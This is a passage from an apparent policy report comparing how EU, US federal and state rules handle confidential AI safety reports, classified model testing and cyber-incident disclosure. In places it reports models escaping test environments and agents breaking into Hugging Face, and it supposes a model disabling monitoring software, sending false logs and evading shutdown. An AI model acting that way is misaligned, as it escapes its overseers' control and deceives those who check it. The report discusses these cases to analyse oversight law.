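Unlike the California and New York laws, the Code separates the text a signatory publishes from the text it gives the regulator. A signatory gives the AI Office its full safety framework within five business days of adopting it. By the time it releases a new model, it also sends a detailed report on the model's risk assessment and safeguards. If the signatory sends an interim report on time and the AI Office accepts that the signatory is acting in good faith, the full report may follow up to 15 business days later.

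The public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and it doesn't have to mark what it removed or explain why. California requires developers to do both as far as secrecy allows, so Californian readers may learn more about what was removed than European readers. Unlike its American counterparts, the AI Office can compare the summary with the original.

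A developer that had redacted a virus-test finding in California could omit it from its European summary without showing that anything was missing, but it should give the AI Office the full figures before or shortly after release. Officials could then judge whether the safeguards were good enough. If the US government had classified the finding, however, the developer couldn't lawfully send it to Brussels without American permission.

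Neither the Code nor Article 78 sets an end date for this secrecy. Members of the public can request documents from the Commission under a separate law, Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission must refuse if release would harm public security. It may release commercially sensitive documents if there is an overriding public interest. None of the three American state acts has such an override. These grounds for refusal generally last at most 30 years, but can last longer for commercial secrets and some sensitive documents. The Commission would probably resist releasing a safety report from an open investigation.

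### The Commission's questions of August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It first used this power on 29 August, when the AI Office sent two sets of formal requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, the AI Office asked developers how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. The number of companies that received the security questions is not public. Some press reports put it at more than 30, but they combine the two sets.

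The Commission sent the security questions after models had broken out of their test environments. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. On 9 October Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had said OpenAI, Anthropic and several unnamed Chinese companies received requests. Two days later the Commission was still reviewing the answers. A request may lead to an investigation, but it doesn't imply that a company has broken the law.

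The Act gives developers no right to redact their answers. A company that withholds requested information or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. Sending EU regulators the kind of redacted answers that OpenAI allegedly gave California's attorney general would therefore risk a large fine.

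If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself and demand technical access to it. The Office is also building secure test environments so it depends less on developers' own results. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model. The office may now enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve documents. It can inspect only premises inside the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work in California, so for logs stored there the office will usually have to rely on a written demand and the threat of a fine.

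### One model, three customers

Suppose that in 2028 a developer sells a new system, built on its own general-purpose model, to three customers in the same country. A public hospital uses it to decide who qualifies for publicly funded treatment, and the police use it to judge how reliable witness statements are. An intelligence service uses a separate edition to pick out intercepted messages that may concern terrorism. All three versions wrongly treat people with foreign surnames as less truthful.

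| | Public hospital | Police force | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Public entry, with a summary of the rights assessment | Non-public entry, without the operating logic or that summary | No entry |
| Technical file | AI Office can demand it from the developer | AI Office can demand it from the developer | No right of access under the Act |
| Report of the fault | Hospital must inform the developer, which must report a serious incident | Police must do the same, but may leave out operational details | No duty to tell anyone |
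| People affected | Can ask the hospital to explain a decision | Can ask the police, unless another law restricts the right | No right under the Act |

If the police had built their version themselves, the technical file would stay at their headquarters, and a national authority would send cleared staff to read it there. If the intelligence service lent its version to the police for an ordinary criminal case, the Act would apply to that use, and the police would have to make sure the version complied.

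The exclusion does the most harm if the intelligence service finds the fault first. Suppose it notices the bias in March, corrects its own procedures and tells nobody, and the hospital discovers the problem in September. For six months the hospital refuses treatment to patients because of their names, while the service knows the software is unreliable. The Act does not require the service to warn the developer, and the developer must correct the civilian version only once it has reason to think something is wrong.

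The service could have reported only the fault with little risk to national security. A two-line notice that the model misjudges people with foreign surnames would not reveal whose messages the service reads or what it looks for. A member state could require such notices in its own law without changing the AI Act. Governments insist that national security is their own responsibility, so they have no reason to wait for the EU to act.

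## Classified testing and government use of AI in the United States

The United States has no general AI regulator, and federal law does not require developers to have their models tested before release. Since June 2026, developers have been able to volunteer new models for federal tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications, decides which models qualify. The test method is classified, and the government keeps most other arrangements confidential. A company may therefore learn something from a federal test that state law requires it to report but federal law forbids it to disclose.

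### From compulsory reports to voluntary tests

President Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) introduced compulsory reporting under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold the states later adopted, had to tell the Department of Commerce about the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The act restricts publication of what companies submit in confidence, so the reports went to a civilian department through a secure channel.

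President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026). Compulsory reporting had lasted less than 15 months, and the department never finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

In a national security memorandum of October 2024, Biden had also divided voluntary testing between civilian and intelligence agencies. He made the US AI Safety Institute, a small unit in the Department of Commerce, the main contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing, and told the NSA to develop classified tests of what models could do in a cyberattack.

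The civilian half has since shrunk. The institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because the president ordered in September that "super intelligence" replace "artificial intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its findings, according to an Associated Press report in El Comercio, *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the center more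 money.

### How the June 2026 order works

Trump's order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. They must consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISSI's parent body, but it has no decision to make. The process has four steps:

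1. The three agencies build a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on has reached that level. The NSA's director decides after consulting CISA and White House officials.
3. If the answer is yes, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else.
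4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early and strengthen their defences.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Federal News Network reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that the shorter period lets companies take part without delaying a release. He also wrote that the process is meant only for a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". The order does not extend these tests to biological weapons or loss of control, both of which the state acts cover.

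Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. Mondaq's article suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds. That seems plausible for companies that want government contracts, but a developer with none would lose little by refusing.

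The order requires secrecy for the benchmarking process, with good reason. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and an attacker could learn which skills the NSA worries about most. These reasons apply much less to the voluntary framework, the set of terms on which companies submit their models, and the order doesn't require the agencies to classify it. Even so, when the framework was ready in August, the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

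CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still confidential in September, when the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, urged the White House to release it. The Freedom of Information Act covers the three agencies that designed the framework, so anyone could request a copy from them. The NSA would probably refuse, because a separate statute protects information about its activities. The Treasury would find it harder to justify withholding the terms of a voluntary programme.

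The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes sending models to federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not rely on developers for funding. Officials would still make the final decision. This would make errors less likely, but the centres depend on the same agencies for much of their work, and the public and the states would get no more information.

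### Who receives the results

Under the order, the agencies share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". A developer is therefore likely to learn how its own model performed, but has no right to that information. The Treasury and CISA, both civilian bodies, help to run the process and presumably see results, although neither regulates AI developers.

The order mentions state and local authorities only as possible users of cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models. A state could therefore defend its networks with a model without ever having seen the model's test results. The order does not forbid the NSA from briefing a state official who has a clearance, but it gives no official a right to a briefing.

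The public is entitled to even less information. CBS News reported that neither the companies nor the government must publish results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered in September that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but that description does not indicate how dangerous the model is.

Two later federal initiatives have not changed who is entitled to the results. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls. They later agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum controls in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Neither milestone requires them to send anything to a regulator. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that the companies also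 agreed to let outside experts work inside their development teams, with the power to blow the whistle. These experts could be an important source of information, but only if the terms let them speak to officials.

In October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition requires no death, injury or financial loss, so the Hugging Face break-in fits it. The agencies also define a near-miss, which the state acts do not. The federal definition of an incident is much better than the states', but no federal law requires anyone to report one.

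### The government's own use of AI

Federal agencies also use AI to make decisions about people. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies for the president, set rules for this in an April 2025 memorandum. The rules apply mainly to high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before use, assess its effects, monitor it, keep people in charge of it and offer a way to appeal.

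An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Letting an agency excuse itself is a weakness, but the agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of it.

The memorandum does not apply to AI used as part of a national security system. Federal law defines these systems fairly precisely. They include systems for intelligence work, codebreaking, weapons and military command, and systems that handle classified information. Systems for payroll and other routine administration do not qualify merely because the army uses them. Officials therefore have less room to relabel an ordinary system than they do under the EU's AI Act, which leaves "national security" undefined.

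Biden's October 2024 memorandum came with a framework to fill this gap. It banned some uses outright, such as letting AI remove human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and set minimum practices for other high-impact uses, which could again be waived. In January 2025 Trump ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda, and it is unclear how much of the framework agencies still follow.

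Most agencies must publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI, but the Department of War and the intelligence agencies don't have to list their individual uses. The consolidated inventory of December 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses, and agencies had identified 227 of them as affecting rights or safety. OMB had given agencies extra time to comply with the rules for most of the 227. Because the inventory leaves out the excluded systems, it can't be used to calculate what share of the government's AI is exempt from the rules.

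### A notice within 24 hours

A mandatory federal reporting channel could give a regulator sensitive facts without making them public. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes the most complete design, modelled on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

Before releasing a frontier model to the public, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. The main claim might be that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat, supported by narrower claims, such as that it cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training find and exploit flaws in realistic conditions. The developer would need evidence for each claim.

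An incident would be any event that weakens one of these claims. For example, if a student with no security training used the model to break into a practice network, the developer would have to report it even though nobody was hurt. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response to contain the harm.

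The agency could also investigate by questioning the model at length, examining some of its internal workings, and reading relevant documents and technical results. If it found a weakness that other developers shared, it could require all of them to fix it. These powers go far beyond those in the state acts, under which an office that receives an incident report cannot demand the unredacted safety framework.

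The definition of an incident deals well with the threshold problem in California's law because it depends on what the developer promised rather than on how many people died. But developers write their own promises, and a company that claims only that its model is "unlikely to contribute substantially" to a cyberattack will rarely have to admit that an event has weakened the claim. The agency would therefore need the power to reject a vague case before release, which would come close to the licensing that the June order rules out.

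Ortega limits the proposal to publicly available models, although he notes that developers could in principle write similar security cases for internal use. The limit matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and one of the two models behind them was unreleased. The proposed regime might have covered the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, if its security case had claimed that the model would stay inside its test environment.

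### Two texts before Congress

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) would require developers to give the NSA any frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A developer that released a model without doing so would have seven days after a warning to withdraw the model and hand it over. After that, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that minimum is about 0.2% of a day's revenue, so the bill's effectiveness would depend on courts imposing much larger fines.

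The bill would also set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST to work out which abilities make a model a serious risk and to recommend good practice. Its members would be officials and outside experts, some of them from AI companies. The Secretary of Commerce would sponsor every member for a Top Secret clearance, and a member who could not get one would lose the seat. This is a workable secure channel, because outsiders could question the intelligence agencies' evidence. The bill does not reserve a seat for a state official.

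The board could meet in private whenever the secretary determined that it would discuss classified information, cybersecurity flaws, threat information, business secrets or anything else exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The last two grounds are too broad for a body concerned with public safety. A session about a model's failure in a biological test could be closed because the developer considers the result proprietary, even if nothing in it would help an attacker. The board would at least have to announce its meetings and keep minutes, so outsiders would know that a closed session had happened.

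Warner's bill would leave incident reporting voluntary. Companies, academics and others could send NIST information about any event that materially increases the danger to life, health, property or the environment. This definition of an incident is broad, but a developer that wanted to hide an incident would have no reason to report it. The text on Warner's website has no bill number and leaves the name of the committee blank. Unless both houses pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, he will have to introduce it again.

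*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), a House proposal from June 2026, would protect AI developers from antitrust law when they exchange information about serious AI risks in good faith, or agree to delay a model because of those risks. Competitors that agree to hold back a product normally risk prosecution. Before coordinating a delay, the companies would have to send the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission a written notice describing the specific risk.

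The two agencies could use the notice only to decide whether to seek an injunction against anticompetitive conduct, and they would have to withhold it from the public "without discretion" and with no end date. If two laboratories told the Attorney General that they were delaying their models because the models had learned to evade shutdown, the Attorney General could not, on a plain reading, pass the notice to CISA or to a state, or use it to open a safety investigation.

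Some protection is reasonable, because companies will not describe their worst problems in a document that prosecutors can use against them. But a ban on using the notice as evidence in other cases would provide that protection and still let one agency warn another. The amendment takes effect only if the House adopts it and the larger bill becomes law.

### When a classified test reveals a reportable incident

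Developers would not have to give most classified results to a state anyway. A high score on a hacking test isn't a critical safety incident under the state acts. Large developers must publish summaries of the risk assessments they carry out under their own safety frameworks, but a test that the NSA designs and runs is arguably not such an assessment.

The conflict arises if something goes wrong during the test. For example, a model might switch off its developer's monitoring software and send the developer false logs while the NSA is measuring its hacking ability. The NSA might then classify its report as Secret and brief two of the developer's employees, who have clearances. The model's behavior seems to fall under the deception category in the state acts, and the exception for tests "designed to elicit this behavior" does not seem to apply, because the NSA was testing something else. The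 developer could reply that the acts exclude risks from lawful federal activity, but that reply is weak if the model would behave the same way for an ordinary customer.

The developer can lawfully tell the state more than its lawyers may first assume:

| What the developer knows | May it tell the state? |
|---|---|
| Its own logs contain false entries | Yes, if its staff found them in its own records and the testing agreement does not restrict them |
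| It gave the NSA access to the model | Usually, if the testing agreement allows it |
| It is withholding something that federal law protects | Yes, unless the existence of the finding is itself classified |
| Unclassified results that the agreement makes confidential | Depends on the state and on the wording of the agreement |
| The NSA's classified findings and methods | No, unless the NSA permits it and the official has a clearance and a need to know |

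The first row depends on where the information came from. A company's ordinary logs are not normally government information, so the government cannot classify them. But if engineers search the logs only because of the secret briefing, a report of what they found may reveal the briefing. A developer should therefore keep a dated record of what it knew before the test and continue its routine checks during the test, so that it can show it would have found the false entries without the NSA's help.

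The fourth row is the most open to abuse. The June order makes access to models subject to "appropriate" nondisclosure requirements, but the wording leaves unclear whether these bind only the government, to protect the company's secrets, or also the company. If they bind the company, a developer could escape a state duty in California by volunteering for a test whose terms forbid disclosure, because California's act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. New York and Illinois have no such clause, so a developer there would have to persuade a court that a confidentiality agreement it had chosen to sign overrides a state statute.

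For classified findings the law is much clearer. Federal law prevails over conflicting state law, so a state court could hardly punish a company for obeying a valid federal ban. An employee who deliberately gives defence secrets to someone not entitled to them can face up to ten years in prison, while a large developer's first failure to report an incident carries a penalty of at most $1 million in any of the three states. A sensible lawyer would therefore advise against sending the state a classified report.

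A federal contractor may have to wait 30 days for an agency to decide whether its material is classified. A company that volunteers a model for government testing may count as a contractor, depending on its agreement. If it does, New York's 72-hour and California's 15-day reporting deadlines could both pass before the company knows whether it may disclose the material.

The two cleared employees may not be the people who write to the state. If they cannot brief the company's compliance staff, those staff may report in good faith that they know of no incident. Clearing one compliance lawyer before the test begins would prevent this. A company that knows about the deception can leave it out of a published report, but secrecy does not excuse a false statement that its monitoring has never failed.

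SB 53's whistleblower clause prohibits the developer from retaliating against an employee who takes the classified report to California's attorney general, but it cannot protect the employee from federal prosecution. The employee could instead go to a federal inspector general authorized to receive the report, although an inspector general has no duty to enforce California's law.

The federal government could remove most of the conflict by adding one sentence to its testing agreements that allows developers to make any report state law requires, as long as they leave out classified details. The NSA could also approve a short unclassified notice with each serious finding. A notice that "the model misled its developer's monitoring software during a test" would cover most of what California's short form requires without revealing how the NSA tests models.

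The state would then know that something had happened, but not how dangerous it was. To judge the danger, it would need at least one official cleared to read the classified report. A Secret clearance would be enough in this example, and a federal agency could sponsor one person in each of the three state offices before any such test goes wrong.

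## Cyber-incident reporting: delays granted on security grounds

Cybersecurity law, like AI law, has to get weaknesses reported without helping anyone exploit them. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, requires listed companies to publicly disclose serious cyber incidents, but the Attorney General can delay disclosure. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require reports to the government, which will keep them confidential. Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer reports to one country's authorities, which may wait before telling other countries' authorities.

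### The SEC rule: publish in four business days unless the Attorney General objects

Since December 2023, listed companies have had to file a public notice under Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The notice describes the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the business. The company may leave out technical details about its systems, their weaknesses or its planned response if publishing them would hinder the repair.

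An ordinary notice shouldn't contain much that an attacker could use, so guidelines from the Department of Justice (2023) allow delay only in limited circumstances. The department asks whether publication, rather than the incident itself, would create a substantial risk to national security or public safety, so even an attack that blacks out a city doesn't qualify if reading about it wouldn't help anyone repeat it.

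A company may have grounds for delay if the attackers used a flaw that has no patch or other reasonable remedy, if sensitive government information is still exposed, or if publication would undermine repairs to critical infrastructure. Federal agencies may also know of grounds that the company doesn't, such as a confidential source or a plan to seize the attackers' servers.

A company applies for a delay as follows:

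1. It contacts the FBI, directly or through another agency such as CISA, preferably before it has finished deciding whether the incident is material.
2. It explains why publication would be dangerous and which of the department's categories applies. It also has to describe the state of the repairs and any earlier delay requests, according to National Law Review.
3. The FBI checks its own records, consults other agencies and sends an assessment to the Department of Justice.
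4. The department decides. If it agrees, it notifies the SEC in writing and tells the company what it may withhold and for how long.

The delay can cover only part of the notice. For example, a company might have to publish the date of an attack immediately but could wait to describe how it happened.

A company that applies for a delay must still file on time if the department refuses or hasn't answered, as Paul, Weiss' *The DOJ FBI Release Guidance Regarding New Form 8-K Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* explains. The first delay lasts up to 30 days from the original deadline, and the department can add another 30. In extraordinary circumstances it can then add a final 60 days, but only for national security. After 120 days, any further delay needs an order from the SEC. If the department ends a delay early, the company has four business days to file, according to Mondaq's *Corp Fin Issues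 New CDIs on Delaying Form 8-Ks*.

A separate SEC rule prohibits companies from disclosing classified information in their filings and takes precedence over Item 1.05, so the 120-day limit doesn't apply to that information.

In June 2024 Matthew Olsen, then head of the department's national security division, said the department had granted delays "on a number of occasions", according to *Cybersecurity: Delay Provisions Being Used* (2024). Neither the department nor the SEC appears to have published a count since.

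The best-known example is AT&T, which disclosed in a filing of 12 July 2024 that hackers had copied records of calls and texts by nearly all its mobile customers over about six months of 2022. The company had learned of the theft claim 84 days earlier, on 19 April, and the Justice Department had approved delays on 9 May and 5 June. The delay had a plausible security reason, because a foreign intelligence service could have used the records to learn who was in contact with whom, but it also left customers without a warning.

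The SEC rule improves on the redaction clauses in the American AI acts because a company can't grant itself a delay and each delay has an end date. But the four days start only when the company decides that the incident is material, so it can file later without anyone's permission by deciding slowly. The SEC requires companies to decide without unreasonable delay, but what counts as unreasonable is debatable. Also, nobody outside the department reviews its decision to grant a delay during the first 120 days.

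### CIRCIA: reports that stay within government

CIRCIA will require companies in 16 sectors, including energy, finance, health care and information technology, to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) cites CISA's estimate that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. A company would have to report an incident within 72 hours of when it reasonably believes the incident occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. It would also have to send updates as it learned more.

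A serious disruption of operations or a substantial loss of confidential data can qualify as an incident, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Nobody has to be hurt, so the threshold is much lower than in the state AI acts.

These duties don't apply yet. CISA proposed its rule in April 2024 but missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and a later target of September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review expects the rule to take effect early in 2027. The final text could still change which companies it covers.

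The statute itself already fixes how the government may use the reports:

- Federal agencies may use them for cybersecurity, to respond to serious threats to people or the economy, and to investigate or prosecute crimes connected with the incident.
- Federal, state and local regulators generally may not use information they obtained solely through a report to take action against the company that sent it. A regulator may do so if it lets companies satisfy its own reporting rules by reporting to CISA.
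- The reports are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and from state public-records laws.
- A person suing the company can't use the report as evidence or demand the drafts that the company wrote solely to prepare it.

These limits protect the report but not the underlying facts. If a company ignored a known flaw for a year, a regulator can still learn this from its own inspection or from an employee. CIRCIA therefore gives companies less reason to leave out embarrassing details, but does not make those companies immune from punishment.

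The protection also depends on cooperation. If CISA suspects that a company has hidden an incident, it can ask for information and issue a subpoena if the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours. CISA may pass subpoenaed information to prosecutors and regulators for enforcement. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) also describes a proposed duty to keep relevant records for two years, which would make a late investigation easier.

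CISA must share each report within 24 hours with the agencies responsible for the affected sector and other appropriate federal agencies. Agencies that receive incident reports from companies must pass them to CISA by the same deadline. If another agency requires substantially similar reports and has an agreement with CISA, a company can file with that agency alone. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

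The public receives much less. CISA can warn infrastructure operators and the public about a threat but must remove the victim's identity. It must also publish anonymous, aggregated findings every quarter, whereas the state AI acts require only an annual report. A customer whose supplier has been hacked can't identify the supplier from these findings. The secrecy also has no end date, because CIRCIA, unlike the SEC rule, isn't designed to make each report public eventually.

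In the meantime CISA relies mainly on voluntary reports from private companies. On 9 November it introduced a more detailed form with standard terms for attackers' methods, so that analysts can spot similarities between attacks. Such comparisons are a large part of the case for giving detailed reports to a central agency, since a company usually sees only the attack on itself.

### The Cyber Resilience Act: one authority first, the others later

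The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", including smartwatches, baby monitors, apps and other software. Its main requirements apply from December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). An AI company that sells an app in Europe probably has to report too.

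Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it to get into a system without the owner's permission. Manufacturers do not have to report a flaw they find before any attacker does.

ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three increasingly detailed reports for an exploited vulnerability. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the platform that receives them.

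| Report | Deadline | Main required contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | Manufacturer, product, a title and, if known, the countries where the product is available |
| Fuller notice | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | General nature of the flaw and the attack, and what the manufacturer and users can do |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Full description, severity, effects and details of the fix |

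For a severe incident, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month of the fuller notice. The timetable resembles Arnold and Llerena's two-stage proposal for AI incidents, but it also delays reporting of the most dangerous information, because a manufacturer doesn't have to describe an exploited flaw fully until users can protect themselves.

The manufacturer normally sends the first two reports to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team in the country where it has its main EU establishment. That team must pass them on without delay to the teams in every other country where the product is available. It must also give its national market surveillance authority the information needed to enforce the Act.

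In exceptional circumstances the receiving team may delay passing on all or part of a notice. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) allows this only if the risks of circulation outweigh its benefits and ordinary handling restrictions wouldn't be enough. One of four further conditions must also apply:

| Reason for delay | When the team must circulate the notice |
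|---|---|
| The manufacturer expects to provide a fix within 72 hours | When the 72 hours end, if no fix has appeared |
| The notice contains enough information to build an attack | When a fix or effective guidance is available |
| The other teams can protect their countries with a partial notice | When a fix or effective guidance is available |
| The team is mediating between the manufacturer and the people who found the flaw | When delay is no longer strictly necessary and those involved consent |

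Only the first condition has a limit in hours. The second condition could justify a long delay if a manufacturer never produces a remedy, although the team would have to keep showing that the delay was strictly necessary. The consent requirement in the fourth condition could also cause trouble if the person who found the flaw refuses.

The team must immediately tell ENISA why it is delaying a notice and when it plans to circulate it. ENISA usually has the notice already, so it can judge whether the reason is convincing. This is a better check than the SEC rule provides, because a second authority knows the facts from the start.

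Under *Article 16 Establishment of a single reporting platform* (Springlex, 2024), ENISA itself can lose access to the full details in "particularly exceptional circumstances". The manufacturer must state in the fuller notice that attackers have exploited the flaw only in the receiving team's country, or that circulating the notice would harm that country's essential interests or create an imminent high risk. ENISA then learns only that a notice exists, which product it concerns, the general nature of the attack and that the manufacturer has raised security grounds. If ENISA suspects a risk to the whole EU market, it may recommend full circulation but can't order it. Because the manufacturer's own statement triggers the restriction, it initially comes close to a self-judging exemption. The restriction ends when the receiving team finds that the grounds no longer apply.

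The Act does not cover products developed exclusively for defence or national security, so, as with systems excluded from the AI Act, no notice is required that could be delayed.

There is little experience with the system so far, and no figures on reports or delays seem to be public yet. ENISA's first report on trends is due by September 2028, and it may not reveal how often teams delay a notice. The platform opened on schedule, but only in English and without a way for companies' software to submit reports automatically, according to Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. It also didn't accept voluntary reports at first. ENISA advises manufacturers to register only when they have something to report, to spare the national teams from checking thousands of accounts.

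### One unpatched flaw under all three rules

Suppose a listed American company sells remote-access software in every EU country and has its main EU establishment in Ireland. On a Monday morning it learns that intruders have used a previously unknown flaw in the software to enter its own network. The flaw is easy to exploit once somebody describes it, and a fix will take three weeks. Suppose also that the CIRCIA rule is in force with the proposed deadlines, and the company decides on Wednesday that the incident is material.

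| Day | SEC rule | CIRCIA | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Monday | Company contacts the FBI | Company begins its report | Company begins its early warning |
| 1, Tuesday | FBI starts its assessment | Nothing due | Irish team and ENISA receive the early warning |
| 2, Wednesday | Four business days begin | Nothing due | Company prepares the fuller notice |
| 3, Thursday | FBI consults other agencies | CISA receives the report and has 24 hours to share it | Irish team and ENISA receive the fuller notice; Irish team delays sending it to the other 26 countries |
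| 8, Tuesday | Filing is due, but the Attorney General allows a delay until day 38 | Company sends updates as it learns more | Delay continues |
| 21, Monday | Company tells the FBI that the fix is out | Company updates CISA | Irish team must circulate the full notice |
| 23, Wednesday | Department of Justice ends the delay | Report stays confidential | Other teams have the notice |
| 29, Tuesday | Company must publish its filing | Report stays confidential | Company prepares its final report |
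| 35, Monday | Investors have the filing | Report stays confidential | Final report is due, with a full description |

If the fix never arrived, the SEC rule would normally require publication by day 128, which is 120 days after the original deadline. CIRCIA would never require publication, and the Irish team's delay would have no fixed end.

The delay of the SEC filing is longer than necessary. The company releases its fix on day 21, and from then on an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software, which reveal much more technical detail than the filing would. Waiting until day 29 therefore protects very little, while people who buy the company's shares in the meantime don't know about the break-in. The Department of Justice could avoid most of the unnecessary delay by setting it to end when the company expects to release its fix.

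Customers have a stronger claim to early warning than investors do. The SEC rule and CIRCIA don't require the company to notify customers individually, although other laws may. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, the Cyber Resilience Act requires the company to inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* describes this as a risk-based duty that doesn't require public disclosure. A Spanish hospital might therefore learn of the flaw from the manufacturer before the Spanish response team knows about it.

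A warning to thousands of European customers could defeat the American delay, because the Attorney General can postpone only the SEC filing and the warning would probably reach the press within days. The European duty to warn customers sets no deadline in hours, so the company has some flexibility. But it would be hard to justify waiting three weeks if attackers were already breaking into customers' networks and users could stop them by turning off one feature.

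An AI incident law could copy something from each mechanism. The SEC rule puts an outside official in charge of the delay and sets time limits. CIRCIA makes candid reporting less risky for companies. The Cyber Resilience Act lets a second authority see most delayed notices. If the law also covered biological risks, it would need a date for reviewing secrecy that doesn't depend on a fix, because no patch can remove those risks.

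The SEC rule, CIRCIA and the Cyber Resilience Act are not substitutes for an AI incident law. The first two apply to the company that is attacked, and the third applies to the manufacturer of a vulnerable product. A developer whose AI agents break into somebody else's servers may be neither, even though it knows most about what happened.

### Vulnerability reports as a target

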